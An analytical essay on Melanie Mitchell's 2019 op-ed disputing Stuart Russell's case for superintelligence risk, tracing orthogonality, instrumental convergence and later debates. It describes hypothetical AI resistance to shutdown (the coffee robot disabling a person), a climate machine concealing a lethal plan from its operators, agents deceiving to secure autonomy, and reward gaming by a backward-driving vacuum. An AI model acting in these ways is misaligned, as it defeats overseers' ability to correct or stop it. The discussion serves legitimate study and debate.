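# Melanie Mitchell's 2019 op-ed "We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'"

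## What the op-ed was answering: Bostrom, Russell and the debate of autumn 2019

*We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* is an opinion piece by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, published in The New York Times on 31 October 2019. Mitchell was replying to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Russell (2019) had published an op-ed in the same newspaper on 8 October, the day Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out. In it, Russell warned that machines more capable than people could do catastrophic damage while pursuing objectives that people had specified badly. Mitchell answered that general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks and situations as people do, cannot exist without common sense and values, so a machine intelligent enough to pose the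 danger Russell described is unlikely to misunderstand its objectives so badly.

Much of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and in particular from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### Superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis

The definition of superintelligence that Mitchell quotes goes back to Bostrom (1997), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Bostrom's 2014 book words the same idea differently, as an intellect that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of mental work. The definition leaves open what such an intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. Neither a chess program nor the scientific community meets it. The scientific community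 can do things no single scientist can but, as Bostrom pointed out, it cannot hold a conversation in real time.

The claim in the book that matters most for Mitchell's reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph. Possible minds can sit almost anywhere on the graph, including the point where enormous intelligence meets the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. Russell gave a more everyday example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a magazine article drawn from *Human Compatible*. A passenger can send a self-driving car to any address, and making the car a better driver will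 not make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

Bostrom had already set out the thesis, with clear caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), two years before the book. There, "intelligence" means something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom distinguished this from richer ideas of reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays. That man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom argued similarly about morality. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a machine could plan brilliantly without grasping them. A few combinations of intelligence and goals are ruled out, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would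 not stay intelligent for long.

So the thesis is weaker than it first sounds. It concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom noted that it does not make any particular pairing of goal and intelligence easy to build. (Bostrom did think that a machine with a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to make than one with humanlike values, but that is a separate claim and needs its own support.)

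The two definitions also conflict somewhat. A superintelligence is defined as surpassing people in general wisdom and social skills, while the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence only as skill at getting things done. Social skill fits this narrower sense well enough, since a machine could predict and persuade people, and know exactly what they want, without caring about any of it. Wisdom fits less well, because most people would hesitate to call a mind wise if it destroyed everything to make paper clips. Mitchell objects on roughly these grounds in her op-ed.

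### The standard model and its subgoals

Russell's argument starts from how engineers build AI. In what he calls the "standard model," people specify a fixed objective, and the machine finds actions that can be expected to achieve it. A route planner, for example, gets a destination and a penalty for each stretch of road. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the programmer supplies a numerical reward r for each step, and the program looks for the behavior that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Everything people care about has to be included in r. Russell (2022) observed in *If We Succeed* that economists, statisticians and control engineers work in much the same way.

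Outside a board game, nobody can write r down completely. This hardly matters with a weak machine, but it matters more with a powerful one. Suppose that what people care about depends on a hundred features of the world and the objective covers three. A weak system can shift those three only a little, and the other ninety-seven stay about where they were. A stronger system can choose among far more plans, including some that gain a little on the three by wrecking several of the ninety-seven. The objective doesn't include the wrecked features, so the system chooses such a plan whenever it scores even slightly higher, and its greater competence makes the outcome worse. Russell compared this to the stories in which a genie grants someone three wishes and the person always uses the third to undo the first two.

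Russell's favourite existing example is the software that picks what people see on social media, whose objective is to get clicks. It can get more of them by showing people what they like, or by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. In the Times op-ed, Russell called the results disastrous for democratic systems. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. The example shows how the mechanism would work, but is much weaker evidence of how much harm it has done.

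A misbehaving machine may resist the obvious safeguard of being switched off, because staying on helps with almost any task. That makes staying on a subgoal, something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Bostrom called the general pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as continuing to exist and keeping their present goals from being altered. The pattern doesn't depend on a fear of death, and it has exceptions. For instance, software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy.

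In a public exchange quoted in the follow-up post *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell illustrated the point with a simple example, a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and a person nearby will switch the robot off with probability p before it fetches the coffee. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it first presses a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1, so pressing the button is better for any p above zero. If pressing the button lowers the reward by c, the robot presses it whenever p is greater than c.

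The mathematics is beyond dispute, but it leaves open whether anyone would build a powerful machine with only that reward and that button. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook and Russell's main opponent in the exchange, thought the scenario needed designers smart enough to create superintelligence yet "ridiculously stupid" about its objectives. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. LeCun also thought the whole discussion premature, writing that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for such systems, "we are arguing about the sex of angels." The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) quoted the remark. Russell's view is that designers don't have to be stupid to specify an incomplete objective, because nobody knows how to write a complete one.

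### Russell's op-ed of 8 October 2019

Russell condensed all this into an op-ed. He began by setting aside the film plot in which a robot becomes conscious and decides to hate humans. He saw the problem as machines that draw on more information and look further ahead than people can, while pursuing objectives that people gave them. Russell wrote that we lose if the objective is wrong and the machine is more intelligent than we are.

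Russell then gave, in a single sentence, the example that Mitchell would seize on. He asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system had the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial concentrations, and "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". As with the ninety-seven missing features, the problem is what the objective leaves out. It covers carbon dioxide, which people produce, but not the people themselves. The system need not misunderstand anything, and could know that its operators would be horrified. But a reader could fairly take Russell's phrase "believes the solution is" to describe a machine that has misunderstood its instructions.

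Russell argued that planning to simply switch the machine off is like planning to beat a superhuman chess program by playing better moves. He compared people who expect superintelligence never to arrive to a bus driver who speeds towards a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission and to accept shutdown, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something people do not want.

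### Mitchell before the op-ed

Mitchell's argument drew on her background in studying how people think. As a doctoral student of Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, she developed Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters (if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?). She continued to study analogy and abstraction, the ability to see one pattern in different cases. In 2019 she was a professor of computer science at Portland State University and an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems in New Mexico.

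About a year earlier, on 5 November 2018, the Times had published Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, which answered optimists about AI. Mind Matters' *Machines just don't do meaning* (2018) reproduces their forecasts. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook wanted AI to beat people at vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years, and Shane Legg of Google's DeepMind expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell was certain that both would prove wrong.

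The title borrows from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". In *Artificial Intelligence and the "Barrier of Meaning"*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Mitchell explained the phrase as the belief that people actually understand the situations they meet, while AI systems, at least those in existence then, do not. Some of the evidence came from vision programs. In one study, mentioned in Slashdot's summary of the piece (2018), researchers pasted a small elephant into a picture of a living room, and the programs began to mislabel other objects. Such failures are good evidence about the programs of 2018 but much weaker evidence about what later systems could do, and Russell's case never depended on the 2018 programs.

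Mitchell's book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* came out in October 2019, the same month as Russell's, and the op-ed is partly adapted from it. In the book, Hofstadter fears that advances in AI could turn human beings into relics. Mitchell saw no sign that superintelligence was near. The book describes a more immediate danger, that people will give AI systems too much autonomy without understanding how limited and vulnerable they are. These systems make errors no person would make, absorb racial bias from their training data, and can be fooled by attackers with surprisingly little effort. Mitchell was therefore also critical of AI, but worried about machines that understood too little rather than the highly competent machines that concerned Russell.

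### Other critics that autumn

Russell expected objections and devoted a chapter of *Human Compatible* to them. In the magazine version, he took on Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but that this does them little good. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The objection closest to Mitchell's came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that understanding the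 trouble would not give the program a reason to avoid it.

Two more critiques appeared shortly before Mitchell's. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 26 September 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. They wrote that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, and that weapons and lost jobs deserve more concern than an accidental takeover.

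David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed *Human Compatible* for Nature on 2 October and found no convincing case that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. One of Russell's examples is a system that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in such a system.

These critics argue from different premises. Zador and LeCun wrote that "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it", which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. They found this reassuring because nobody has to give a machine a wish to rule. The coffee robot is a direct reply to them, because it disables a person without any such wish. It is not an effective reply to Leslie or Mitchell, who would deny that a machine behaving that way has general intelligence. On its own, that denial could be just a choice about how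 to define the term, and a machine that doesn't meet the definition might still be very dangerous. For the denial to count against Russell, it needs reasons why such a capable planner could not lack common sense and values, and Mitchell's op-ed is mostly an attempt to give them.

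## The argument of the op-ed, step by step

Mitchell opens with Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that misinterpret their three laws, and treats Russell's warning as a recent example of the same fear. She focuses on the kind of machine that Russell and Bostrom have in mind, an idea she thinks rests on "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence", and spends little time on how a badly chosen objective does harm.

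In the scenario Mitchell describes, a computer that reached human-level general intelligence would quickly surpass it. It would read every existing book and document and make discoveries that increased its powers. It would have no emotions or irrational biases and would not need sleep. It would be more flexible than any person while keeping the "speed, precision and programmability of a computer". Yet if put in charge of the climate, it would lack the common sense to see what is wrong with killing everyone. Mitchell calls this machine superintelligent "yet strangely mechanical", and doubts that any real machine would be both.

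### The main argument

Mitchell does not number her steps, but they run roughly as follows.

1. Human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system". Emotions, desires and a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy belong to it and "can't easily be separated".
2. The same will hold for any machine with general intelligence. Mitchell gets from people to machines with the single word "Similarly".
3. Nobody will therefore find it easy to insert objectives into such a machine. They will develop along with the rest of its intelligence, because it will be "embedded in human society and culture".
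4. General intelligence cannot exist without "common sense, values and social judgment", so the machine will have these too, and they will temper the way it pursues its objectives.

If all four hold, Russell's climate machine is not a likely product of greater intelligence.

Mitchell states these steps without qualification. A paragraph later, she writes "I can't prove it" and then gives her belief that general intelligence can't be isolated from human shortcomings, either in people or in "machines that operate in our human world". This belief nearly repeats steps 1 and 2, so her admission applies to the main argument.

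The argument depends mostly on step 4, since the first three steps could all be true of a dangerous machine. Step 3 also gives some reason to worry. Mitchell writes that objectives will not be easily "inserted" or "aligned", and if nobody can set a machine's objectives, nobody can guarantee what they will be. Russell had also given up on inserting a fixed objective, and wanted machines to learn what people prefer. In *Existential risk from AI*, an interview by the podcast host Jeremie Harris (2021), Mitchell said that such learning would have to resemble a child's upbringing, in which an autonomous agent absorbs values from a culture. Harris asked whether somebody might bring the machine up badly, and Mitchell thought it possible but a very distant risk.

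Harris also suggested a more charitable reading of the climate example, in which the machine's plan is subtle and has side effects that nobody foresees, as when King Midas got his wish and turned his family to gold. Mitchell had not seen that subtlety in Russell, but she called it "a good counter-argument to what I'm saying" and gave her own example. Bitcoin's creators were brilliant and wanted a decentralized currency, but she doubted that they had foreseen the environmental harm from mining it. They presumably had common sense, values and social judgment. So step 4 rules out, at most, the crude version of Russell's example, in which the machine fails to notice that people object to dying. It doesn't establish whether a machine that did notice would care.

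### From people to machines

A psychologist could accept step 1 without accepting step 2. The parts of an evolved system may be inseparable because the task requires it, or only because evolution happened to build the system that way. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, and neither function could be removed without damaging the other. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley realised that a flying machine could get lift from a fixed wing and thrust from a separate source, as aeroplanes do. Someone who had studied only birds would have had good evidence that lift and thrust are inseparable, but would have been wrong about flight in general.

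Perhaps intelligence differs from flight, and nothing can plan across every area of life without something like desires. But to establish step 2, Mitchell needs a reason why general intelligence requires emotions or selfhood whatever the thinker is made of. In the op-ed, she offers little beyond her remarks on the usefulness of biases.

Mitchell gave her best answer later, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating "pure rationality" from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human thought and objectives. This shifts the burden of proof to Bostrom and Russell, who assume such a separation is possible but have no example of a generally intelligent mind that shows it. Her point is fair but limited, because psychology and neuroscience study evolved minds and could hardly have found a case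 of pure rationality even if engineers could build one. In the same paper, Mitchell lists the extent to which emotions, biases, objectives and the body can be disentangled as an open question, a much more cautious position than the claim that general intelligence "cannot exist" without values.

Step 2 is easier to defend if it is limited to machines that operate in the human world, which are the machines Mitchell writes about in the op-ed. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, she explains that machines will need "the same basic knowledge about the world" that human thinking rests on if they are to work with people. Her examples in the Harris interview are driving, cleaning houses and fighting wars, all of which involve predicting what people will do and understanding why they do it. This seems right, but it shows only that a useful machine must know a great deal about people, not that it must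 share the emotions and desires she listed in step 1.

Mitchell has since distinguished more sharply between human and machine minds. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she took up the description of AI as an "alien" kind of intelligence, one that learns and reasons very differently from people even though it is trained on human language. This does not contradict the op-ed, because she was talking about existing systems rather than the general intelligence the op-ed discusses. Still, the more machines can do by non-human means, the less we can infer from the structure of the human mind about what a machine mind must contain.

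### Biases as a part of intelligence

Mitchell gives a reason to think the integration is no accident. She suggests that human intelligence evolved largely so that people could function as a social group, and that the emotions and "irrational" biases people usually regard as defects may be what makes them general thinkers and not "narrow savants". She told Harris that people most likely have big brains because they live in complicated social environments, and that much of what those brains do is model what other members of the group are up to.

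Some of this is true of any learner. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to give the next one. Infinitely many rules fit, including rules that continue with 7 or with 500, and the three numbers give no basis for choosing between them. A learner has to favor some rules before it sees any data, or it can't generalize beyond the data. In this technical sense, every general intelligence has biases.

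But a preference for simple rules is very different from favouring one's own group, or from minding a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Mitchell needs biases like these to be necessary. Their usefulness to people living in groups would explain why people have them, but it wouldn't show that a machine must. She says this "seems likely", and it may be, but it is less reassuring than she makes it sound. If general intelligence does bring desires and a strong sense of autonomy, the machine would have wishes of its own, and people, who also have such wishes, do each other plenty of harm.

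### Why a thinking computer might add slowly

Mitchell's remaining argument comes from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which Hofstadter asks whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast and answers "perhaps not".

The argument depends on a distinction between two levels, which can be seen when someone adds up a grocery bill. At the lower level, neurons constantly combine incoming signals, which amounts to very elaborate calculation. At the upper level, which Hofstadter calls the symbol level, the person thinks about milk and prices. The person adds column by column, carries the one and sometimes makes a mistake, because nobody can load the prices into their own neurons and read off the total. Hofstadter considered this lucky, since people with access to the neurons behind their thoughts would get "addle-brained". Mitchell agrees that the barrier is useful, because it lets people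 think about what matters for survival without being overwhelmed by the details of their own brain activity.

A thinking computer would be in the same position. Its chips would include circuits for fast arithmetic, but its thoughts would be patterns at a much higher level, and like a person, it would have no direct access to the workings beneath its thoughts. GPT-3, a language model (a system trained to predict text) that OpenAI released in 2020, was a rough example. Its hardware did arithmetic very fast, but as Harris pointed out, GPT-3 could do some sums with three-digit numbers and failed with longer ones.

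A person who wants the total quickly uses a calculator, though, and a machine could do the same. Even without access to its own circuits, it could send the numbers to another program and get the answer back in a fraction of a second. Hofstadter anticipates this in the same passage of the book. He allows that designers could give the program a pocket calculator, but replies that it would then perform like a person with a pocket calculator. It would combine a reliable but mindless part with an intelligent but fallible one, and nobody could count on the combination to be right.

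That is also the best answer available to Mitchell, and it is partly correct. A calculator doesn't help someone who multiplies when they should have divided. But Russell's argument only requires a machine that is much more capable than people, not one that never makes mistakes, and a fallible thinker with instant access to thousands of tools could well be that capable.

Some advantages of computers don't depend on a program having this kind of access to its own workings. Engineers can run the same program on chips that are twice as fast, which speeds up the thinking level along with everything beneath it. They can also make a thousand copies of the program or leave it running all night.

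Hofstadter's argument does better against programmability. If a machine's objectives exist only as patterns at the level of thought, no engineer can open a file and type in a new one, just as no surgeon can add a wish to a brain. That supports step 3. (It is bad news for anyone hoping to correct a bad objective afterwards.)

The two-level picture also does not specify which kinds of hardware can support thought, and Hofstadter's own intuitions about this proved unreliable. In remarks quoted in *douglas hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and ai*, he admitted that he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

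### The timeline and the policy conclusion

Mitchell predicts, in parentheses, that general AI will take "many decades, if not centuries" to create, if anyone ever creates it. She gives no separate argument for this forecast. Her main argument doesn't depend on the forecast, because it concerns what such a machine would be like whenever it arrived.

The estimate was longer than many specialists would have given. In the 2016 and 2018 surveys of AI researchers that Mitchell cites in her 2021 paper, the median respondent saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060, though opinions varied widely. She distrusts such forecasts because of the field's record. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such periods of excitement repeatedly ended in disappointment and lost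 funding. This record is a good reason to doubt a confident short forecast, but it is weaker support for a long one, since it mainly shows that experts have been poor judges of how hard the problem is.

Mitchell's policy conclusion is narrower than the headline, which the Times's editors wrote and which she has said she would not have chosen. She thinks it is "fine to speculate" about aligning an imagined superintelligence with human objectives. But she writes that without more insight into the nature of intelligence, such speculations will remain science fiction and "cannot serve as a basis" for real-world AI policy.

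Mitchell suspects that superintelligence without humanlike limitations is "a myth," but she does not claim that machine intelligence is impossible. The op-ed ends with the hope that people and "our future thinking computers" will eventually understand how thinking works. *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of her 2019 book, found it almost surprising that she sides at the end with researchers trying to give computers common sense. She also does not claim that AI is harmless. When she spoke to Harris, she added to the dangers described in the book, including fake images and video, surveillance, and militaries that trust autonomous weapons too much, and she called for regulation and international treaties.

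It is harder to say whether not understanding intelligence is a reason to wait. Mitchell reports the opposing argument, that even a small probability of such a dangerous event justifies preparing now, but she doesn't answer it directly. Russell had pointed out that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If the machine is fifty years away and making it safe will take thirty, the work has to begin within twenty years. If either estimate could be wrong by twenty years, the work ought to begin now. So "many decades" is a reason to wait only if the solution will be quick, and nobody knew that it would be.

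Mitchell's best answer is that nobody can prepare for something they cannot describe. Astronomers could at least measure the path of Russell's asteroid, and engineers would know what deflecting it involved. When Harris asked how likely superintelligence was without socialization, Mitchell said it was hard to speculate about something when she wasn't sure what it meant. She would wager, though, that no machine could reach human intelligence without growing up in the human world. She said the danger was one that "we don't even quite know how to frame".

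Preparing for a catastrophe is worthwhile if p × f × D is greater than k, where p is the probability of the catastrophe, D is the damage it would do, f is the fraction of the expected damage that preparation would remove, and k is the value of what preparing uses up, including attention taken away from dangers that already exist. People who worry about superintelligence usually stress that D is enormous. Mitchell thinks p is small, but her more interesting doubt is about f. If rules that a government wrote in 2019 would have no bearing on the machines that eventually arrive, f is close to zero, and a large D makes little difference.

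This is a serious objection to regulating imaginary machines in detail. It is a much weaker objection to research, because research increases f. Mitchell asks for more insight into intelligence before anyone makes policy, and getting that insight requires research. Russell's proposal to replace the standard model was also mostly a call for research, so he and Mitchell were closer on this point than their op-eds suggest.

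## Replies and restatements, 2019 to 2023

Russell had answered much of Mitchell's argument before she published it. Most documented replies address her 2021 and 2022 restatements of the argument, not the op-ed itself. Many of them repeat Russell's point that a machine can know what people want without wanting it too.

### Knowing and caring

The point comes from the October 2019 magazine article, where Russell answered Rodney Brooks by working out what Brooks had assumed about a program that subverts human society to reach its goals. If the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, those problems must involve something people value that the goal left out. The machine may be well aware of the problems, but it ranks plans by the goal alone, so they don't count against the plan and are, Russell wrote, "none of its concern."

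Three versions of the climate machine illustrate the difference. Each has the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level of about 280 parts per million. The first does not understand people. It does not know that its operators took their own survival for granted, and it treats killing everyone as one more way to cut emissions. The second understands people very well and could write an accurate page on why its operators would be horrified. It still plans to kill everyone, and uses its understanding only to keep the plan secret until nobody can stop it. The third understands people equally well and rejects the plan because of what it would do to them.

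Suppose each machine gives a plan the score −G + wH, where G is the gap that would remain between the carbon dioxide level and 280, H is how well the plan turns out for people, and w is the weight the machine puts on H. Greater intelligence makes the estimates of G and H more accurate, but nothing in the formula ties w to intelligence. If w is zero, even a perfect estimate of H has no effect on how the machine ranks plans. Knowing about people still helps the machine reduce G, because operators who foresee the plan will switch the machine off, leaving the carbon dioxide level unchanged. Caring, in this sense, requires only that w be large enough to affect the choice, not that the machine have feelings.

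Mitchell's argument is strong against the first machine, which cannot tell what its operators meant. Such a machine would also be bad at predicting what they do next, so it is unlikely to defeat them. Russell fears the second machine, which uses its common sense to carry out the plan. Mitchell also rules out this machine in the op-ed, where she wrote that general intelligence cannot exist without values. But her objection to Russell's example is that the machine lacks common sense, and that objection does not apply to the second machine.

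Russell's answer also has a gap. It is true "by definition", as he says, of a machine that ranks plans by a fixed goal, but Mitchell doubts that a generally intelligent machine would work that way. Russell's evidence is that reinforcement-learning algorithms accept any reward signal, so engineers who work within the standard model take the orthogonality thesis for granted. That was good evidence about the programs of 2019, but none of them had general intelligence.

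He also appeals to the philosopher David Hume, who in his view refuted the idea that enough intelligence brings the right goals with it. Hume argued that reasoning can find the means to an end but cannot supply the end. Philosophers still dispute this, but even if Hume was right, his argument doesn't quite answer Mitchell's. She expects a machine to pick up decent values from the society in which it learns to reason, as children do, rather than to arrive at them by reasoning.

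### If nobody can insert the goals

Another reply accepts Mitchell's claim that a machine's objectives will develop along with the rest of its intelligence, and concludes that this makes control harder. The weight w would come from the machine's upbringing, and nobody could set it or look it up.

Parents have the same problem, and most children turn out tolerably well. But unlike a child, a machine might not share most of its makers' instincts, take years to grow strong, or be limited in the damage it can do if it turns out badly.

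The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry in March 2021, at a Santa Fe Institute workshop where Mitchell gave the opening talk. According to the summary of his talk in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), Dennett argued that agents have reasons to deceive, withhold information and secure their own autonomy, whatever their other goals. He therefore advised against building artificial agents that monitor and redirect themselves, and said that machines should propose solutions and people should choose among them.

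This is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's claim in the op-ed that autonomy, among other things, can't easily be separated from intelligence. If she is right, Dennett's division of labor is possible only for machines without general intelligence, and his warning applies to all the others.

### The debate of February 2021

Russell and Mitchell debated each other on the podcast of the Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion was that the pursuit of true AI is among the main threats to human existence today. Russell argued for the motion and Mitchell argued against it.

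The Computing Community Consortium, an American research body whose council included Mitchell, published a summary. Russell compared a fixed objective to King Midas's wish and called for a new foundation for AI, but did not know how long it would take to build or how much time was left. Mitchell replied that seventy years of research had shown that superintelligence was far away, and that nearer dangers such as surveillance and bias deserved more attention. She thought the most useful thing anyone could do was to understand intelligence better.

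Mitchell and Russell disagreed more directly about what "intelligent" means. Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to finish some simple task would lack common sense that even people have, and that calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake. Russell used "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, whether good or bad for people, so such a machine could be superintelligent in his sense but not in hers.

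I think their disagreement was partly, but not entirely, about what a word meant.

Terminology aside, Russell and Mitchell disagree about which machines are possible. Russell thinks a machine could outmanoeuvre every government on earth and still be indifferent to what it was destroying, while Mitchell thinks this is very unlikely.

### The 2021 paper and embodied cognition

In April 2021 Mitchell published *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, which sets out four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. Her discussion of the fourth, "Intelligence is all in the brain", includes a passage that repeats the op-ed's argument, in places word for word. Mitchell also names the orthogonality thesis and Bostrom's paper clip machine, neither of which appears in the op-ed.

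The paper's larger addition is embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body, perception, action and emotion. In the op-ed, machines would get their objectives from being "embedded in human society and culture", and its argument didn't depend on their having bodies. Mitchell contrasts embodied cognition with the older picture of the mind as a kind of computer, in which the senses supply the input, the brain does the thinking and the body carries out the result. On the older picture, building human-level AI means matching the brain's computing power and then finding the right software. She adds "No body needed!" after quoting the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thought 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software.

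She cites neuroscientists' findings that the brain structures that control thinking are richly linked to those that control the senses and movement, and that abstract thought uses the brain's maps of the body and its surroundings. She also cites psychologists and linguists who argue that many abstract concepts, perhaps all, are based on physical ones, as shown by everyday metaphors such as grasping an idea, falling behind with the rent and feeling close to a friend on another continent.

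All this evidence is about people. It supports the claim that human thought relies on the body, but a machine might do the same work by other means, depending on what the body contributes. A comment under *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the body lets a learner experiment. A learner with hands can push a block, then leave it alone, and compare the results. Because everything else stays the same, the difference shows what pushing does. Someone who only watches videos of blocks has a much harder time telling causes from coincidences. If this is what the body contributes, a robot arm or an accurate simulation could provide it too.

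Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Mitchell's paper. He found embodied cognition a slippery idea. If it means that concepts draw on several senses, he argued, CLIP, an OpenAI system trained on images and text, already had something like this. If it means that thought is tied to perception and action, programs trained by reinforcement learning have both.

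Ngo agreed with more of the op-ed than most critics did. He thought it plausible that AI systems would have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and common sense, and that early descriptions of them as purely rational were misguided. But he argued that none of these traits gives a machine the right goals. "Sociopaths have all these traits," he wrote, "but we wouldn't want them to have superhuman intelligence."

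The remark is effective partly because Mitchell had changed her wording. In the op-ed, general intelligence requires "common sense, values and social judgment". The paper's list of closely connected attributes includes emotions, desires, selfhood, autonomy and a commonsense understanding of the world, but not values, and a sociopath can have everything on that list. The person who had posted the paper on the forum went further, suggesting that emotions might make a machine more dangerous.

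The LessWrong reviewer accuses Mitchell of "over-anthropomorphizing", or reading human traits into machines. He or she agrees that a dangerous paper clip machine would need a fairly accurate model of the world, but sees no reason it would have to adopt human values. The reviewer imagines a machine trained only on simulated physics, whose only power is to decide where clouds go. It might discover that putting clouds in a thousand exact places triples paper clip production, for reasons no person could follow.

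This example is less convincing than Ngo's. Paper clip production depends on owners, workers and customers, so a simulation good enough to find those thousand places would have to include people's behavior, and the machine would learn a great deal about people. That would make it the second climate machine, as the reviewer's argument requires, but the example gives no independent reason to think such a machine would remain indifferent.

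### The *Quanta* essay of December 2022

Mitchell returned to the subject in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, which Quanta Magazine published on 13 December 2022. An excerpt on the Santa Fe Institute website includes her example of a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalized it whenever the front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backward.

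Mitchell writes that alignment researchers see an existential risk in machines' "inability to discern what we really want them to do". This describes the first climate machine better than the second. A vacuum cleaner that knew exactly what the programmer meant would still drive backward if it maximized the same reward, because the reward doesn't depend on what he meant.

The essay is more convincing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers what reward would explain their behavior, instead of being given a reward by a programmer. Researchers had used such methods to teach programs to play video games. Mitchell doubts that these methods will soon teach machines kindness or good behavior, which depend much more on context, and thinks machines must first be able to grasp humanlike concepts.

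That is a real difficulty for Russell's proposal. A machine built to satisfy human preferences would have a large w, but if its estimate of H were badly wrong, it could do great harm while trying to help. So even someone who fears only the second climate machine has reason to want the research into concepts and common sense that Mitchell recommends.

Critics objected most to Mitchell's account of what alignment researchers believe. She wrote that these researchers imagine a machine that becomes superintelligent with no goals of its own, "instead waiting for goals to be inserted by humans". The critics answered that much of the risk comes from nobody knowing how to insert a goal. They described the field in 2022 more accurately than Mitchell did, though her account had some basis, since Russell's own op-ed had warned of what happens "if we insert the wrong objective". But the orthogonality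 thesis doesn't require a machine to lack goals until humans insert them.

### The debate of June 2023

By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the dispute had a much larger audience. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, a debate on 22 June about whether AI research and development poses an existential threat sold out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Mitchell and Yann LeCun.

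The Hub, a Canadian news site, published pre-debate interviews with all four participants. Mitchell said that existing AI systems have no agency or desires: "They don't want anything." She said these systems had learned only from language, whereas people have acted on the world since they were babies and know much that nobody has written down. She would not guess what AI might be like in 500 years. She also argued, as she had not in the op-ed, that institutions and technologies form layers of protection against any sudden shock. Malicious use was the only route to catastrophe she found plausible, and she did not believe even that would destroy humanity.

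Bengio answered the point about desires by arguing that survival can be a subgoal, as Russell had with the coffee robot. He added that a system that needs to survive may also need to control its surroundings, which could include deceiving the people around it. Resilience is also less reassuring against an opponent that plans than against a storm or a crop failure, because the opponent can look for gaps between the layers of protection.

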